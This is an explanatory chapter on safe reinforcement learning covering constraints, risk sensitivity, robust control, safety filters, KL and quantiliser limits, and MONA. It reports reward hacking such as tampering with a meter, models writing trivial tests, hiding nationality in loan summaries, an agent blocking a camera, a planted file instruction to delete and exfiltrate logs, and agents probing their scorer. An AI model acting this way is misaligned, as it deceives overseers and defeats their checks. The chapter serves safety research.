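In the usual method, the agent maximises reward minus λ times cost, where λ is the Lagrange multiplier. The solver raises λ while the expected cost is above the limit and lowers it while the expected cost is below the limit.

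Suppose each repair of the pump releases one unit of poisonous gas, and the regulator allows a discounted total of 1 unit from a pump that starts out working. Repairing whenever the pump is worn returns 77.1 but releases 1.53 units. Never repairing returns 61.4 and releases none. The two policies score equally when the multiplier λ, the penalty per unit of gas, is 10.3. Under the best permitted policy, the operator repairs a worn pump with probability 0.31 at each step, which releases exactly 1 unit and returns 71.7. The multiplier is also the rate at which the return rises as the limit is relaxed, so allowing another 0.1 units would add about 1.03 to the return.

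The guarantee covers an average, so a limit of one accident a year permits a policy that causes ten accidents in one year out of ten and none in the others. It also covers only the costs the designer wrote down. Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, points out that an agent can satisfy every constraint and still exploit a faulty reward. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, object that constraints merely move the difficulty from writing a reward to writing limits.

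The objection is fair, but the second task can be easier, because a designer can set a limit on an attribute without knowing exactly how much it is worth relative to everything else. In the earlier example of the factory that traded air quality for output, a floor of −1 on air quality would have limited the loss of utility to about 0.5, though the designer would have had to think of air quality to set it.

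### Making bad outcomes count for more

Risk-sensitive control replaces the expected value of the total cost C with

(1/θ) log E[exp(θC)],

which the agent minimises. The number θ, which is above zero, sets how strongly the agent avoids risk. The exponential gives large costs extra weight, and the logarithm turns the result back into units of cost. With θ = 0.5, an even chance of a cost of 0 or 10 counts as 2 × log(0.5 + 0.5e⁵) = 8.6. The agent therefore prefers a certain cost of 6, although the gamble costs only 5 on average. For small θ the formula is close to the mean plus θ/2 times the variance, and below about θ = 0.08 the agent would take the gamble. As θ grows, the gamble's cost approaches 10, the worst case.

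Exponential utility has a practical advantage over other ways of expressing risk aversion, because rewards the agent has already received multiply the expected utility of every option by the same factor. They therefore don't affect the choice, so the state needn't record them, and a modified Bellman equation still holds.

Certainty equivalence, however, fails. In the linear-quadratic problem with x′ = x + u + w and a noise variance of 1, setting θ = 0.1 raises the best gain from 0.618 to 0.725, and the gain approaches 1 as θ approaches 0.25. Once θ reaches 0.25, the problem has no solution, because rare large disturbances make the expected exponential infinite whatever the controller does.

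The guarantee holds only if the probabilities and the cost function are correct. Risk aversion can even make the effects of a faulty cost function worse. For example, an agent that is rewarded for a pump's meter reading could rewire the meter to give the same high reading at every step. Operating the pump honestly gives variable rewards, so risk aversion makes tampering more attractive.

Singha applies caution to the reward itself, reducing its weight where several value estimates disagree or where the people scoring the behaviour disagree. She reports up to 93.6% fewer incidents of reward hacking on simple benchmarks, with synthetic annotators in place of people. The method assumes that large errors in the reward come with disagreement, so the reward for an exploit that fooled every annotator in the same way would keep its full weight.

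### Designing for the worst case

In 1978 John Doyle examined the standard optimal controller for linear systems with noisy sensors, which applies the linear-quadratic gain to the Kalman filter's estimate. He showed that there is no amount of error in the model, however small, that such controllers can always tolerate.

His proof used an unstable system with two state variables and a sensor that measures only one of them. When the penalty on deviations is 60 times the penalty on control effort, and the disturbances have 60 times the variance of the sensor noise, the optimal controller stabilises the system if the model is exact. If the actuator is more than 1% stronger than modelled, the system becomes unstable, and heavier weights can shrink this margin arbitrarily close to zero. The scalar system, whose controller has a gain of 0.618 and measures the state directly, remains stable even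 with an actuator more than three times as strong as modelled. A controller that is optimal for one model is therefore not guaranteed to work on a slightly different one.

Robust control makes the tolerance part of the problem. The designer specifies a set M of possible models and looks for the policy that

maximises the minimum, over all models m in M, of the expected return J_m(π).

Suppose the pump's chance of wearing is somewhere between 0.1 and 0.4 per step. In the worst case, 0.4, repairing a worn pump is still the best policy and a working pump is worth 60.3, so the operator can rely on at least that much. If someone offers 65 for the pump, a robust operator, who plans for the worst case, sells it. An operator who trusts the estimate of 0.2 keeps it, because at that rate it is worth 77.1. If the estimate is right, the robust operator loses 12.1 by guarding against a higher chance of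 wear.

Worst-case design is closely related to risk sensitivity. The gain of 0.725 is also the best reply to an adversary who chooses every disturbance w to raise the cost, but incurs a penalty of 5w² for each one. A smaller penalty allows larger disturbances and corresponds to a higher θ.

The guarantee covers only the models in M, so a narrow set brings back Doyle's problem and a very wide one makes the agent too cautious. Singha notes that robust reinforcement learning usually deals with errors in the dynamics, not in the reward. If the reward is wrong, a robust controller achieves the wrong outcome more reliably. A designer could instead take the worst case over several candidate rewards, but this fails if they all leave out something that matters, as with the cleaning robot and the carpets.

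### Safety filters

A safety filter checks each action the agent proposes, allows safe actions and overrides the rest. It does not change the agent's reward, so it can work without information about the agent's goal.

The filter must act before anything has visibly gone wrong. Suppose a car moves 4 metres per step, and its driver can cut the speed by 1 metre per step just before each move. The car needs 3 + 2 + 1 = 6 metres to stop. Five metres from a wall it hasn't hit anything, but no action can save it. Reachability analysis finds such states by solving a control problem whose score is the closest approach to failure:

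V(s) = max over policies of the minimum over t of ℓ(s_t).

Here ℓ(s) is the distance from failure, which is negative once failure has occurred. The safe set consists of the states with V(s) ≥ 0. If the car is 10 metres from the wall, the filter lets the driver hold the speed for one step, which leaves 6 metres, and then brakes the car.

A control barrier function h avoids solving the whole problem. It is positive inside the safe set and zero at the edge, and the filter limits how fast it may fall. *Large Language Models in the Loop* (2026), a survey, describes the usual form. The filter picks the control closest to the agent's proposal among those that satisfy

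dh/dt ≥ −α(h),

where α is an increasing function that is zero at zero. If a robot controls its speed directly, h is its distance from a wall and α(h) = 0.5h, it may approach at 5 metres per second from 10 metres away but only at 1 metre per second from 2 metres. Someone has to find an h for which a suitable control always exists. Distance alone wouldn't do for the car, which can't stop at once.

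Both methods guarantee that a system starting in the safe set stays there, provided that the model of the dynamics and the definition of failure are right.

Most guardrails for language models instead classify text and refuse to continue if it looks harmful. Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025), in *From Refusal to Recovery*, object that refusing isn't always safe, because an agent that stops steering near an obstacle will hit it. They trained a billion-parameter language model to estimate V from written descriptions of a scene and to choose recovery actions. When this guard steered a simulated car by itself, it reached the goal in 77% of runs and failed in 19%. A guard that saw the true positions failed in 13%. GPT-5, set to minimal reasoning and prompted to do the same job, failed in 59%.

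The same guard also improved the success of several driving agents when it intervened only in danger. A classifier trained to predict immediate collisions was much less useful, even with a good recovery policy, because its alarm often came too late to prevent a crash. In a shopping task, the guard kept the basket within a $50 budget for seven of eight starting baskets, and GPT-4o did equally well without special training.

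These results are far from guaranteeing safety. A trained network only approximates V, and the driving guard detected only 56% of the actions after which its own recovery policy failed. Pandya and colleagues also needed a simulator that can reliably determine whether harm has occurred, and many tasks have no such simulator.

Other researchers have applied filters to robots and to text. *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (2026) describes systems that calculate which states a language model's plan could reach and discard unsafe plans. *BarrierSteer* (2026) uses examples labelled safe or unsafe to learn barrier functions on a language model's hidden states, the numbers the model computes while writing. Singh, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation*, add a minimum distance from the boundary of the toxic region and prove that, under stated conditions,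 generation never comes closer. They tested this in simulations on a small transformer. For text, the boundary depends on a classifier, so if the classifier mistakes harmful text for harmless text, the filter will let that text through.

### A certificate for any agent

*Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability* (Baheri and Wei, 2026) obtains a bound on risk by simplifying its model of the agent's environment. Engineers define the state by choosing a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether the agent may write files and whether it is in a protected directory. The actions are types of tool call, and one action, HALT, hands control to a person.

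Logs of earlier tasks give an estimate of each transition probability. Around each estimate, the method places a set C(s, a) of probabilities that the data can't rule out. It then calculates the worst risk of reaching an unsafe state within k steps:

V_k(s) = max over permitted a, and over q in C(s, a), of Σ q(s′) V_{k−1}(s′).

The method calculates risk by value iteration, using harm in place of reward and assuming the worst agent and the worst plausible model. If the risk exceeds a chosen budget, the method forbids additional actions until the risk is within the budget.

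The certificate is hard to obtain. Suppose an action has two possible outcomes, one of them harmful, and all 4,000 recorded uses ended well. For its estimates to hold for 100 such state–action pairs at once with 95% confidence, the method must still allow for a 3% risk of harm each time the agent takes this action. If an action could cause harm and has no recorded uses, the method treats harm as certain.

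Baheri and Wei tested the method in a file-system sandbox with six tools, using logs from a competent scripted agent that had never caused harm. When a filter treated the estimated probabilities as exact, it certified zero risk, but an adversarial agent then caused harm every time. The robust filter forbade 4.2% of the state–action pairs and stopped the adversary completely. They then put language models behind the same filter. In about a quarter of the episodes, a file contained a planted instruction to delete the production logs and email them out.

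| Controller | Unsafe without filter | Unsafe with filter | Success without filter | Success with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted agent | 0% | 0% | 99% | 99% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | 71% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 79% | 0% | 3% | 39% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 21% | 0% | 55% | 55% |

None of the 1,050 episodes across seven controllers ended unsafely. The 3-billion-parameter model did better with the filter because it had been skipping a confirmation step. When the filter blocked its next move, the model went back and completed that step.

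The bound covers every agent that acts only through permitted actions, including one trying to do harm. Developers can replace the model without recalculating anything. But the engineers must list every possible result of each action, and the chosen facts must capture everything relevant about the past. A statistical test on the logs can expose a bad choice of facts, but passing it doesn't prove that the choice is good. When Baheri and Wei removed confirmation from the chosen facts, four of the seven testable state–action pairs failed the test.

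The certificate is feasible for six tools in a sandbox because a short list of facts can record their possible effects, but a command line allows too many effects for such a list. With a command line, the engineers would have to either treat most commands as potentially harmful, leaving the agent with little to do, or accept that the certificate doesn't cover some kinds of harm.

### Staying close to a trusted policy

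A designer can limit how far an agent moves from behaviour that seems acceptable, instead of describing harm. The KL penalty used in language-model training does this. Suppose a reference policy gives a sound answer with probability 0.99 and an exploit with probability 0.01. The proxy reward is 1 for the sound answer and 2 for the exploit, whose true worth is −10. Maximising the proxy reward with a KL penalty of weight β multiplies the odds of the exploit by exp(1/β).

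| Policy | Exploit's share | Proxy score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 1% | 1.01 | 0.89 |
| β = 1 | 2.7% | 1.03 | 0.71 |
| β = 0.2 | 60% | 1.60 | −5.6 |
| β = 0.1 | 99.6% | 2.00 | −9.95 |

If all proxy rewards lie within a range of width R, no outcome becomes more than exp(R/β) times as likely as it was under the reference policy. With R = 1, that factor is 2.7 for β = 1 and about 22,000 for β = 0.1. To use this bound, the designer has to know roughly how often the reference policy does harm and how severe that harm is.

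In this example any optimisation makes matters worse. Marklund and colleagues prove that a little optimisation can nevertheless be useful, even when the proxy carries almost no information about the true reward. Their earlier theorems concern an agent that maximises the proxy fully. In their third, which they call Goldilocks' Law, the agent picks a probability distribution P over whole policies to

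maximise λ × (expected proxy reward) − KL(P, P₀),

where P₀ is uniform over the best policies available to an agent that knows nothing about its environment or the designer's goals. The number λ, which acts as 1/β, measures the pressure to optimise. For any amount of information above zero, however small, there is a proxy that carries no more than that amount and a λ for which the agent's expected true reward exceeds that of the uninformed policies. The theorem requires only that, with some probability, these policies differ in how good they really are.

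When λ is small, the true return changes by about λ times the covariance of the proxy and true returns under P₀. So if policies that score well on the proxy tend to have slightly higher true returns, a small λ helps. The theorem establishes that a suitable proxy and λ exist, but it gives no method for finding them, and the gain may be tiny. Marklund and colleagues also recognise that limiting an agent's capabilities limits how useful it can be.

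Laidlaw and colleagues start from a similar condition. Their definition of reward hacking requires the proxy reward to correlate with the true reward under a reference policy, which they call the base policy. For example, average speed is a reasonable proxy for short commutes when people drive in their usual way. Given this correlation, they prove a lower bound on how much the true reward improves with a suitable penalty. A stronger correlation allows a weaker penalty.

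Their result favours two changes to the KL penalty. One is to compare occupancy measures, which record how often a policy visits each state and takes each action there, rather than only action probabilities. Suppose a robot goes through a door that the base policy uses 1% of the time, then spends 99 steps in the room beyond, acting as the base policy would there. The KL penalty on its actions averages only about 0.05 over the 100 steps, although the robot has spent nearly all its time in states that the base policy rarely visits.

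The other change is to replace KL with the χ² divergence, Σ μ(s, a)²/μ₀(s, a) − 1, where μ and μ₀ are the two occupancy measures. This gives a much larger penalty for making rare events likely. The penalty for making a one-in-a-million event certain is 13.8 under KL and almost a million under χ². When a language model writes a single reply and the whole reply counts as one action, only this second change makes a difference.

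Laidlaw and colleagues tested the penalties on traffic control, pandemic policy, blood-glucose regulation and language-model training. Occupancy penalties gave higher true reward than action penalties in every environment, and χ² penalties were usually less sensitive than KL penalties to the choice of weight. In some environments, the researchers had trouble finding any action penalty that both prevented reward hacking and allowed a worthwhile improvement. The guarantee is relative to the base policy, so it is of little use if that policy is bad.

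### Quantilisers

Jessica Taylor proposed a limit that ignores how high an exploit scores. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where she worked, gives the example of a maximiser that trades on the stock market to win money and doesn't care whether it causes a crash. A quantiliser doesn't take the highest-scoring action. It ranks the actions by the proxy and draws at random from the top fraction q, keeping the relative probabilities of a trusted base distribution. Its probabilities are

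π(a) = π₀(a)/q for actions in the top fraction, and 0 for the others,

with an adjustment for an action that straddles the boundary.

A quantiliser makes no action more than 1/q times as likely as it is under the base distribution, so its expected harm is at most 1/q times that of the base distribution. In the two-answer example, a quantiliser with q = 0.1 picks the exploit 10% of the time, whether the exploit's proxy reward is 2 or 20. With a reward of 20 and a KL penalty of β = 1 instead, the agent would pick the exploit almost every time.

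Demski and Garrabrant compare quantilisation to drawing from a large heap of apples with one rotten apple in it, which is probably safe even though nobody has checked the apples. They ask where the trusted distribution would come from. Records of human behaviour are an obvious candidate, but they contain few examples of tasks that people can't do. The bound on harm also weakens quickly if the agent quantilises each step separately. Over ten steps at q = 0.1, a harmful sequence could become 10^10 times as likely, so the agent has to rank and sample whole plans.

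*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, suggests that weakening optimisation may not be worthwhile, because it restricts an agent's good planning as well as its bad planning. It describes a shorter planning horizon as more promising.

### Short horizons with approval

Reducing γ to zero removes any benefit from a plan that pays off later, but it also removes useful foresight. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, put the foresight back through an overseer. Their method, myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval, trains the agent to choose the action that

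maximises r_I(s, a) + r_A(s, a).

The first term is the immediate reward. The second is an overseer's judgement of how much the action improves future prospects, which the overseer makes without seeing its results.

With γ = 0 and without an overseer's approval, the operator never repairs the pump. An overseer who understands pumps would value having a working pump at the next step at 0.9 × (77.1 − 64.4) = 11.4. Adding this approval to the reward gives repairing a score of −5 + 11.4 = 6.4, against 4 for running, so the operator repairs the pump. Rewiring the meter, which an ordinary operator with γ = 0.9 valued at 900, earns nothing during the step it takes and doesn't get the overseer's approval, so the operator with γ = 0 has no reason to do it.

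Farquhar and colleagues prove more generally that a MONA agent choosing an action has an incentive to influence the present state, reward and approval, but not any later state or reward. An ordinary reinforcement learning agent has an incentive to influence all of these. Farquhar and colleagues also compare the two kinds of training in three environments.

- In a coding task, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote tests and then a program that had to pass them. With ordinary training it learned to write correct but trivial tests, and its programs did badly on hidden ones. With MONA it scored lower in training and better on the hidden tests. (The researchers had prompted the model to start out as a bad programmer, so that training had something to improve.)
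- In a loan task, the model summarised an application without the applicant's nationality, then made a decision from the summary. The data made nationality a perfect predictor of the right answer. With ordinary training the model learned to hide nationality in the tone of its summaries, describing the same finances as reassuring for a Welsh applicant and worrying for an English one. With MONA it did not.
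- In a small grid world, an agent was supposed to push one box into a hole. With a long horizon it blocked the camera that would have ended the game, then pushed in both boxes. With a horizon of one step it did the job as intended.

The approval must not depend on real outcomes. In one version of the loan task, a fixed copy of the model made the decision, and the approval was based on how that decision scored. The hidden signals came back, because a summary that leaked nationality again led to a higher reward.

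MONA also doesn't prevent exploits that take a single step. In the coding task, a model could write a program that recognises each test and returns the expected answer. It could also mislead the overseer about the action being judged. The designer therefore has to choose steps small enough for the overseer to judge. The overseer's understanding also limits what the agent can learn. Farquhar and colleagues mention move 37 in AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol, which turned out to be brilliant. An overseer would probably not have approved it, because it looked like a blunder to expert players.

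In January 2025, MONA's developers judged that the systems of the time didn't need it and recommended better monitoring first. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were following a multi-step plan to learn how their scorer worked. MONA would keep later rewards from reinforcing such plans during training, but it would not remove them from a model that had learned them another way, such as by imitating text.
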